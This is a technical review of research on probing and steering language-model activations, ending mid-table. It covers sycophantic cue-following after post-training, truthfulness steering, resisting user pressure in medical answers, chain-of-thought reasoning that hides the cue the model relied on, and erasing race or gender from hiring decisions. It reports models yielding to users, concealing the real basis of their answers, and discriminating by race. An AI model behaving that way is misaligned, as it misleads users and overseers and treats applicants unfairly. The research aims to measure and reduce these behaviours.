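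| Model | Base: flipped | Base: share | Post-trained: flipped | Post-trained: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 0.3% | 5,953 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 1.6% | 5,222 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 6.6% | 5,626 | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7.6% | 7,146 | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | 54% | 3,677 | 24% |

In four of the five families, the base model rarely followed the cues and the post-trained model often did. Shares are a better comparison than counts because the base models had far fewer usable cases. Qwen is a clear exception, and its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and generate some of it. That might explain why the base model behaved like an assistant, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

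They then computed a direction as the difference of means between flipped and resisted cases, using last-token activations from every layer. To test whether this direction transferred across datasets, they built it from all but one of a cue's datasets and scored it on the one left out. The average AUROC for the post-trained models ranged from 0.69 in Mistral to 0.82 in Qwen, compared with 0.5 for random directions. These averages exclude the cue based on outcomes, which had only one dataset.

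Most base models flipped too rarely to allow the same analysis. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave the base models the same prompts and tested whether their activations could predict which cases the post-trained version would flip. Question difficulty alone might make flips predictable, so they repeated the test without the cue and compared the two scores. Among the four families other than Qwen, the cue raised the average AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The effect was clearest for a user's suggestion, where the AUROC was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For the other cues, the averages were 0.54 and 0.52.

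A base model could perfectly represent a cue such as the user's suggestion and still fail the main test, so this result is not evidence that base models do not represent the cues. Every prompt in the test contained a cue, whether or not the post-trained model had followed it, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting one. It had to detect how susceptible the post-trained model would be to the cue.

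The scores for post-trained models may also partly reflect uncertainty. A model is probably easier to sway when it is uncertain of an answer, and its activations could show that uncertainty even without a cue. Gupta and colleagues ran the test without cues on base models. Running it on post-trained models too would show how much their scores of 0.69 to 0.82 depend on the cue. They did rule out the simpler explanation that the direction encodes particular answer letters, since balancing the letters changed the average AUROC by at most 0.041.

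Checkpoints from OLMo's training help show when the change happened. Among questions the model knew, the share it flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The average AUROC was already 0.755 at that point and ended at 0.759 after later training on preferences and rewards. Most of the measured change in this model's activations therefore came before any training on preferences. This may not hold for models from other developers, who use different data and methods.

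Post-training did not produce a single direction for following cues. A user's suggestion and a fabricated earlier reply both anchor the model to an answer, but the cosine between their directions ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. In Qwen, the directions for a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers and the "squares" examples were very similar, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.85. In Llama, only the directions for the suggestion and the irrelevant fact were clearly related (0.56). The separation between cues resembles Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes transferred less well to sycophantic lies in chat models than in base models.

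Gupta and colleagues also subtracted each cue's direction from the activations while the model answered. They set the strength for each model so that it kept at least 90% of the answers it had got right despite the cue. This corrected 7% to 20% of the flipped answers, compared with under 5% for a random direction at the same strength. The random-direction control, which the mortgage experiment lacks, makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. However, most flipped answers stayed wrong, and the experiments cover only single-letter answers given without reasoning. In an unpublished pilot with step-by-step reasoning, the directions were much weaker and mostly unrelated to those found in the single-letter experiments.

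## Steering experiments on truthfulness

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether directions that separate true statements from false ones in a model's activations can also make its answers more truthful. They add these directions to the activations while the model answers questions. Reported gains range from zero to more than 30 percentage points, partly because papers count three different outcomes as "success".

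Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. This table gives invented probabilities, in per cent, for three possible replies.

| | Sydney | Canberra | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Shifted margin | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Changed answer | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Corrected error | 35 | 55 | 10 |

Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Steering may weaken its preference for Sydney but leave Sydney the most likely answer. It may also produce an answer that avoids the falsehood but tells the user nothing. The user learns that the capital is Canberra only if steering corrects the error. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this strictest standard to TriviaQA, where steering succeeds only if the expected answer replaces a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, it counts any truthful choice,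 which can include choices the model would have made without steering.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each.

"Inference-Time Intervention" gave the model TruthfulQA questions followed by true or false answers and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. It trained a linear probe on each head's outputs to tell true answers from false ones, then steered only the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate on held-out examples. For each of these heads $h$, it computed a unit vector $\theta_h$ as the steering direction. The difference between the head's mean outputs for true and false answers gave a better direction than the probe's weights.

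While the model writes its answer, the method shifts the output $x_h$ of each chosen head at every new token:

$$x_h \;\to\; x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Li and colleagues chose $\alpha = 15$ for LLaMA-7B, which moves each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations. This is far outside the heads' natural range, but most of the model's heads are not steered.

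On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, although the paper's abstract calls it truthfulness.

This method can make the model evasive. As the steering strength $\alpha$ increases, the model replies "I have no comment" more often, which makes it more truthful but less informative. The combined score therefore rises at first and then falls, so a developer has to choose an $\alpha$ near the peak.

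Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions to three other benchmarks, all in multiple-choice form. Accuracy rose by roughly five points on Natural Questions, one and a half points on TriviaQA and four points on the exam questions in MMLU. These gains are much smaller than Alpaca's, but they are evidence that the directions did more than fit the wording of TruthfulQA.

### Later tests of the method

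Alpaca was a weak model, and newer models score much higher without steering. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reimplemented the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found no gain. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports a small gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat. *REAL* (2025) reports a large gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it chooses heads differently from the original, so it tests an improved version of the method.

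| Study | Truthful, before and after | Informative, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 66.0 → 68.0 | 69.0 → 65.0 |
| *The Truth Stays in the Family* | 56.4 → 57.6 | 25.6 → 27.8 |
| *REAL* | 57.5 → 80.6 | 25.8 → 39.8 |

Sun's result is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. He tested it on only 100 questions, where the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 59% to 56%. With so few questions, we can't tell a small gain from a small loss, though an improvement anything like Alpaca's would have shown up. He also tried steering strengths of only 0.5, 1 and 5. If his units match those of Li and colleagues, his steering was at most a third as strong as theirs.

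The combined scores are not comparable across studies either. Multiplying the two shares for Sun's unsteered model gives 46%, but 59% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The product is lower because truthful answers were more likely than average to be informative.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of method. Sun had language models grade another technique, a small trained component that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens. One judge scored the technique 1 point above the unmodified model with one prompt and 3 points below it with another prompt, while a different judge scored it 21 points below. Differences between judges probably explain part of the wide gap in informativeness in the table.

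Developers can also use a prompt, which is simpler than steering. When Sun asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason step by step, its combined score on 200 TruthfulQA questions rose from 61% to 73%, and its TriviaQA score rose by 5.6 points. The same request raised Qwen2.5-7B's TriviaQA score by 16 points but did not improve its TruthfulQA score. A steering method for current models should have to outperform this kind of prompt as well as the unmodified model.

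Two other papers provide some evidence that steering transfers across datasets. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) adds a classifier to determine when to steer, and reuses the classifier and vectors from TruthfulQA on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The method outperformed unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat and inference-time intervention. Performance was measured by the share of probability the model gave to the true options in a multiple-choice test, so the result shows that probability shifted toward those options, but not how many answers changed. *REAL* reused the attention heads it had chosen on TruthfulQA for two tests of multi-step questions, and exact-match accuracy improved on both.

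### A direction built from instructions to be honest

*Representation Engineering* derives its direction from instructions instead of labelled answers. It places true statements after an instruction to be honest or to be dishonest, and looks for the direction along which the activations differ. This direction distinguished the two instructions on new examples more than 90% of the time. Subtracting it led a model that had answered honestly to claim that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. Adding it led a model to name Mount Everest despite an instruction to lie.

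The paper then steered two chat models on TruthfulQA, using the original multiple-choice format with one correct option. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| One fixed honesty vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Small added weights, trained to imitate steering | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| A new vector for each question | 47.9 | 54.0 |

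The most successful method runs each question once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one, then adds the difference between the activations. This takes more than three times as much computation. The fixed vector and the added weights came from general instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA, so they could not reflect surface cues learned from that dataset.

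*Representation Engineering* attributes the low unsteered scores largely to dishonesty, but the scoring method could explain them more simply. The standard test takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and a model can assign high probability to a popular misconception without asserting it. When the researchers instead asked the 13B model to rate how truthful each option was, it scored 50.3% without steering, close to the best steered result. TruthfulQA's creators have since recommended the two-option version of the test over the standard one, as *DISCO* (2025) notes, so the older gains are also hard to compare with new ones.

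### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues, whose probes found both general and domain-specific truth directions, tested whether these directions affect answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 verified questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. They measured the margin

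$$\log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. Domain-specific directions raised the margin by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

These effects are small. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 1.05. If the wrong answer is twice as likely as the correct one, making the correct answer the more likely one takes an increase of more than 0.69, about 14 times as much.

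Domain-specific directions also had the most effect where it was least needed. They raised the margin by about 0.10 on the tenth of questions where the model already favored the correct answer most strongly, but had almost no effect on the tenth where it favored the wrong answer. The directions that helped made the wrong answer less probable and left the probability of the correct answer unchanged, so they widened the gap between two given options without making the model more likely to write the correct one. Liu (2023) had found a similar pattern in an MIT thesis, *Truthfulness in Large Language Models*, where a probe reduced a model's confidence in wrong answers but was less effective at moving it towards right ones.

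The test was also easy in one respect, because the wrong answers came from other questions. The model preferred the correct answer about nine times in ten, but choosing the right name over an unrelated one does not mean that it could have produced the name unaided.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes information about facts with information about sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the margin even more, which supports this explanation. They conclude that a general direction may be good enough to monitor a model, but changing its behaviour requires directions from the relevant domain.

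### The best probe is a poor steering vector

Both Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means steers better than a trained probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the directions between these two. They defined a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula corrects for that variation, as a good probe does. When $\lambda$ is very large, the correction disappears and only the difference of means remains.

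In the earlier example of an activation $(\pm 1 + c,\; c)$, where $c$ is unrelated to truth, suppose $c$ has variance 4. The formula gives a direction proportional to $(4+\lambda,\; -4)$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes the logistic probe's direction, (1, −1). With $\lambda = 4$ it is (2, −1), and with $\lambda = 400$ it is almost exactly the difference-of-means direction, (1, 0).

Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so to compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each one until all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on truthfulness with TruthfulQA and on sentiment with restaurant and business reviews.

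Probing worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance per coordinate (4 in the example), with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times that value, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe's direction in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when the layer also varied. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction moved the margin between the true answer and the best false one only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means.

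The geometry explains most of this. Near the best probe, the cosine with the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the difference of means itself. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the component along the difference of means is 0.42 times that of a direct push. The rest of the push goes into coordinates that help a classifier but hardly affect the answer.

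Their other predictions were less accurate. They expected some direction in between to steer at least 10% better than the difference of means. This prediction failed for truthfulness in all three models. It held for sentiment, but when the probe and the steering test used matching text, the gain remained only in Qwen. Matching the text also produced an exception to the general pattern in Gemma, where the direction near the best probe moved the truthfulness margin 1.3 times as much as the difference of means. The difference of means is therefore a sensible default, but developers still need to check it.

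Sadeghi and Becker also translated directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over guessing, while translated steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The steering vectors lost more than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance.

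The finding that different directions work best for probing and steering is convincing for these models, but its scope is narrow. The truthfulness experiments used a single dataset both to find the directions and to test them. They also measured margins, so a direction that steers "better" may not change any answers.

### Turning errors into abstentions

Sadeghi and Becker did look at the answers in a separate experiment. They asked the same three models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. For each question, each model gave one main answer and five random samples. If none of the six was correct, they classed the error as "confident" when at least four samples repeated the main answer and "uncertain" when at most two did.

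They then steered the models towards "unknown", using the difference between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was. The table shows the percentage-point increase in abstentions.

| Main answer before steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident error | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering removed many uncertain errors, but also a modest number of correct answers. A random direction with the same side effect raised abstention on the uncertain errors by only 1 to 9 points, so the choice of direction mattered. Almost all the confident errors, which are the most likely to mislead a user, remained.

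Steering corrected few errors. The best candidates for correction were questions where the main answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was right. Steering corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% in each of the other models, while a random direction corrected 6% in Llama, 6% in Qwen and 9% in Gemma. The groups contained only 33 to 71 questions, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that steering retrieved facts. Sadeghi and Becker think steering only changed answers that were already nearly tied with another. The vector points towards "unknown" and was not designed to retrieve answers, so this is a hard test of correction.

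### Why steering cannot supply missing knowledge

A standard steering vector is the same for every question. It can make a model more cautious or less likely to repeat popular misconceptions, but it contains no information about specific facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

If a different person had won that award but the model had learned the same things in training, its weights would be identical. A steering vector built from questions on other subjects would also be identical. The steered model would therefore give the same answer in both cases, although the correct answer differs, so it could be right in one of them only by luck.

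The argument applies only to facts that are absent from both the model and the prompt. If the model has learned the fact but tends to say something else, steering it toward truthful answers in general may be enough to make it state the fact. This favors steering on TruthfulQA, whose questions are about well-known misconceptions that many sources correct. A developer could also train a vector to make the model produce one particular name, but the name would then come from the training example, as it does in fine-tuning.

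A higher truthfulness score after steering can mean that the model recalled more facts, repeated fewer myths or declined more questions. Researchers can distinguish these by counting the answers that changed from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and to refusals.

### Resisting pressure in medical questions

A model doesn't need to know an answer beforehand if the prompt contains it. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) gave two Google models a patient's record, asked about its contents, and then contradicted the answer. For instance, if the record listed the patient under Medicine, the user insisted on Endocrinology. The user first gave no evidence, then claimed to have checked the record, then expressed complete certainty, and finally cited a doctor.

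One method extends inference-time intervention with separate directions for hallucination and sycophancy. It builds each direction from pairs of replies to the same question, one faithful to the record and one that gives in. It ranks attention heads by probe accuracy, then keeps only those whose removal weakens the desired behaviour. This extra step excludes heads that contain a signal the probe can detect but don't affect the output.

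The method also decides when to steer. Each chosen head's output $h$ becomes

$$h + \alpha\, s\, \rho(t)\, \sigma\, v$$

where $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and the direction $v$ play the same roles as before. The gate $s$ is a detector's score between 0 and 1 for the user's latest message, and $\rho(t)$ makes the push fade after the first few tokens. If the gate is at zero, the model runs unchanged. On ordinary questions, the hallucination gate opened about 4% of the time and the sycophancy gate about 2%, and the answers stayed nearly identical.

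Each model faced 600 sequences of increasing pressure, based on 200 records. Without steering, MedGemma-1.5-4B gave in at some point in 570 sequences. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in sooner in 12. Gemma-3-12B held out longer with steering in 487 sequences and gave in sooner in 48.

Tripathi and colleagues count a sequence as a "rescue" if the steered model held out longer, even if it resisted only one more message before giving in. A smaller test on ten records shows the final answers more clearly. Under pressure from a doctor's authority, neither unsteered model kept its answer for any record, while the steered models kept theirs for 80% to 100% of records, depending on the model and the type of question.

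These effects are large and would be valuable in a medical assistant. But a rescue preserves a correct answer that the model has already given, rather than correcting an error. The comparison is also weak, because the models received only a one-line instruction to use the patient record. An explicit instruction to trust the record over the user might have achieved much of the same effect.

A model that resists pressure could also reject corrections. To test this, Tripathi and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into the conversation and asked the steered model to recheck the record. Gemma never denied the record's contents in 100 cases, and MedGemma did so twice. The researchers did not test whether the models would accept correct new information from a user, such as an allergy missing from the record. The controls were also less independent in Gemma, where steering against one of the two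 problems sometimes affected the other.

### When the test setting matters more than the training setting

The medical vectors came from examples much like the test questions. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, examined what happens when the examples and test questions differ. To test a kind of honesty about reasons, they gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a leaked answer, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the cue.

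To build each vector, they took the average activations for reasoning that mentioned the cue and subtracted those for reasoning that did not mention it. They tested every vector on every setting, using four cues on one dataset and one cue on three datasets. Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3-12B, the largest of their three models. With the professor cue, it raised the share of that model's answers that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on the reasoning test BBH and 6 on the science test GPQA.

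How well a vector worked depended mostly on the setting in which the researchers applied it. They compared each transferred vector's effect in the test setting with the effect of that setting's own vector, and with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting.

| Correlation of the transferred effect with | Across cues | Across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| the effect in the test setting | 0.87 | 0.97 |
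| the effect in the training setting | 0.11 | 0.22 |

In Qwen-3.5-9B, for instance, vectors built on BBH and MMLU did little on those datasets but increased mentions of the cue on GPQA. A developer who tested such a vector only on the dataset used to build it would have discarded it. Testing a Gemma vector only on MMLU would have led a developer to overestimate its effect on other datasets.

The correlations with the test setting are somewhat inflated because both measurements use the same questions and the same unsteered answers. When Nguyen and colleagues used a different half of the questions for each measurement, the correlations fell to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across datasets. Halving the sample also adds noise, so the true values are probably higher than these.

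When Gemma-3-12B chose the cued option on MMLU, its reasoning left out the cue in 31% of cases before steering and 5% after. Greater reliance on the cue seems unlikely to explain this change, because the model chose the cued option only slightly more often after steering (35% of cases, up from 32%). However, its accuracy on MMLU dropped by 7 points.

Nguyen and colleagues used overfitted probes to choose a different layer for each combination of dataset and cue, which seriously weakens the comparison between settings. A vector from MMLU and one from GPQA could differ in effect because of the layer, the dataset or both. Building and testing all the vectors at one fixed layer would separate the two effects.

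## Removal experiments: taking demographic information out of decisions

Steering leaves the differences between applicants in place, so researchers who want decisions that ignore race or gender try to remove the part of the activation that differs between groups. The mathematics of removal is well understood, but the effect on decisions is harder to predict. Two studies of hiring found conflicting results on whether a removal built on one task works on another.

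### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method that removes one direction at a time. It trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute such as gender, removes the component along the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are always at right angles to one another. If each has length one, then after $n$ rounds a vector $x$ has become

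$$x - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x \cdot w_i)\, w_i$$

The process ends when no new linear classifier does better than guessing.

After 35 rounds of removal on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The words no longer formed the male and female clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found after earlier edits. But occupations kept many of their old neighbours, and the correlation between an occupation's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

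The method needs many rounds because it removes the direction that classifies best, which usually differs from the direction between the group averages. Take the earlier example of an activation $(\pm 1 + c,\; c)$, with the sign now standing for gender. The best classifier uses (1, −1). Removing that component leaves $(\pm 1 + 2c)/\sqrt{2}$ along the direction (1, 1), so the averages still differ and a second classifier can use the difference. Removing the component along the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves only $c$, so one step removes the signal. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that in practice one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

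### What LEACE guarantees

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result. A linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if the groups' mean activations differ. This holds for any convex loss, such as the one used to train logistic probes. Differing means are necessary because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If all the groups share one mean, the predictor can therefore do no better than one that gives everyone the same output.

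LEACE is the smallest affine edit that makes the means equal. For two groups whose means differ by $\delta$, with overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the published formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{(x-\mu)\cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The edit measures each activation along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, a direction a good probe would use, but moves it along $\delta$, the difference of means. Every activation then has the same score on that probe.

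Later layers may recompute information erased from an earlier one, so Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the previous edits had already changed. When they erased part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B this way, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, but some of that damage came from the method itself, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

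The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose the activations in one group are 2 and −2, and those in the other are 1 and −1. Both means are zero, so a logistic probe trained on them does no better than chance, but the absolute value always identifies the group. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could use such a pattern. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the edit.

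### Equal averages can hide differences within a job

A more practical weakness appears when the attribute and the task are correlated. Suppose that 80 of 100 nurses are women and 80 of 100 professors are men, and that one coordinate of the edited activations has these values:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 5 | 8 |
| Professors | 0 | 3 |

Women average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, and men average 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. Because the averages are equal, the erasure is perfect by the LEACE standard, but anyone who knows a person's job can still tell that person's gender from the value.

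He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. In the example, if women and men had equal values within each job, all nurses would have some value $a$ and all professors some value $b$. Equal averages for women and men would then require $0.8a + 0.2b = 0.2a + 0.8b$, which holds only if $a = b$, so the coordinate would no longer separate the jobs. An edit can therefore equalise the groups overall or within each job, but doing both destroys the linear signal for the job. The paper's experiments used image models. In all four models tested on photographs of faces, attributes were still readable within task classes after LEACE. The proof applies to any vectors, including a language model's activations.

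Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT computes for each biography in the Bias in Bios dataset. Among people with the same occupation, the typical gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised that occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. The gap may have returned because erasure makes the average vectors for women and men equal overall, but not necessarily within each occupation.

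Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem. In each round, they trained the gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. On BERT, this nearly halved the gap, from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They also removed 300 directions, one per round, so the smaller gap may be due as much to the number of directions removed as to the choice of training examples.

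### SHIFT and the case for deleting words

All these methods need examples in which gender and occupation vary separately. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor a man, the two labels are identical, and erasing one erases the other. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method designed for this situation, called SHIFT, which relies on a person's judgement about which features are relevant to the task.

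They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They then estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy and kept the 67 most important. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to the occupation and set them to zero. The test set had equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. The results, in per cent, were:

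| Method | Occupation accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any itself. Removing 55 neurons instead of features worked much less well (75.5%), even though the researchers chose those neurons using the balanced data.

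The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) argues that the task is too easy to show that SHIFT is useful. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding, where the model has not yet done any processing, so they mostly detect individual words. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then training an ordinary probe gave 93.7%.

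The objection is largely right, although the 93.7% came from a different layer than the original experiment used. At the original layer, deleting words gave 86.5%. SHIFT did what its designers intended, but the experiment is not evidence that anyone needs it for this task. One commenter who accepted the criticism noted that SHIFT can still reveal an unwanted cue nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know which words to delete. That advantage matters more for race in job applications, where the cues include names, colleges and other details that an employer may want to keep.

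### Race in admissions and hiring

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed information about race from two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, while they made yes-or-no decisions. The ADMISSIONS task gives the models an applicant's name, grade average, number of activities and number of strong recommendation letters, and one of 20 universities. The HIRING task gives them a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals, and one of 40 jobs. Only the name indicates race, and it comes from lists of 100 names for each of four groups.

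Their BiasScore measures how often the decision changes with race when the qualifications $q_i$ stay the same:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\{D(q_i, r) : r \in \text{Asian, Black, Latino, White}\}\big)$$

Here $D$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the four decisions. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma scored 13.54 on ADMISSIONS, so 27% to 31% of profiles got different decisions under different names. A model that rejects everybody scores 0, the best possible score, so the score is meaningful only alongside the acceptance rate.

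The paper gives two figures for Gemma's bias in admissions. According to the abstract, Gemma admits 26% more White than Black applicants, while the text describes a 15% discrepancy. The paper does not explain why they differ, but the first is probably a ratio and the second a difference in percentage points, since admission rates of about 73% and 58% would fit both. In a later table the rates are 62.00% and 49.75%, a gap of 12 points, or 25% in relative terms. The abstract also reports that LLaMA hires 60% more Asian than White applicants, which again makes sense only as a ratio, because the gap in the corresponding table is 33 points.

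Asking these models to be fair did not work. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score from 13.54 to 19.60 on ADMISSIONS and from 8.55 to 20.34 on HIRING. Other wordings made Gemma reject nearly every applicant, while most of them made LLaMA accept nearly every applicant.

### Finding and averaging out a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, to find where Gemma represents race. The method looks for a subspace (a set of directions) where swapping the contents between two applicants has the same effect as swapping their names.

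Suppose that Scott has strong qualifications and Deandre has weak ones. The model processes both applications. The method takes Scott's activation at the last token and replaces the part inside a candidate subspace $R$ with the same part of Deandre's activation:

$$h' = P_R^{\perp}\, h_{\text{Scott}} + P_R\, h_{\text{Deandre}}$$

$P_R$ keeps the part of an activation inside $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. The target is the decision the model makes when it reads Scott's qualifications under Deandre's name. Training adjusts $R$ so that the edited model gives this decision as often as possible. A subspace that also carried qualifications would fail, because it would bring in Deandre's weak grades.

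In Gemma, swaps in the best subspace gave the right decision 85% of the time for ADMISSIONS (layer 10 of 18) and 84% for HIRING (layer 12). LLaMA reached only about 72%. These subspaces are large, using 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072. They capture whatever in a name affects the decision, which could include class or gender as well as race.

To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan either replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all races or projected it out. The acceptance rates for Gemma are in per cent:

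| | BiasScore | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMISSIONS, unedited | 13.54 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| ADMISSIONS, averaged | 5.75 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| ADMISSIONS, projected out | 2.60 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| HIRING, unedited | 8.55 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| HIRING, averaged | 5.31 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| HIRING, projected out | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

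Averaging reduced the score by 57% on ADMISSIONS and 38% on HIRING. Projection reduced it more on ADMISSIONS but made Gemma reject every applicant on HIRING. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size made Gemma reject every applicant on both tasks. Projection is a drastic edit because it removes a quarter of the dimensions. Averaging is safer because it keeps the activation near its usual range.

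The results for LLaMA were worse. Averaging lowered its score on ADMISSIONS from 14.20 to 9.58 but raised it on HIRING from 26.79 to 37.84. The hiring rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%, while the rate for White applicants rose from 50% to 85%. If the subspace had held all of the model's information about race, the rates should have converged. The reversal suggests that the rest of the activation also carried information about the names and influenced decisions in the opposite direction.

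### Does the race subspace transfer?

Nguyen and Tan then applied Gemma's ADMISSIONS subspace to three new settings: the HIRING task, admissions profiles formatted as a bulleted list, and admissions profiles that explicitly state the applicant's race. The last two columns give the results for a random subspace. Changes in acceptance are in percentage points.

| New setting | Score, unedited | Score, averaged | Change in acceptance | Score, random | Change in acceptance |
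|---|---|---|---|---|---|
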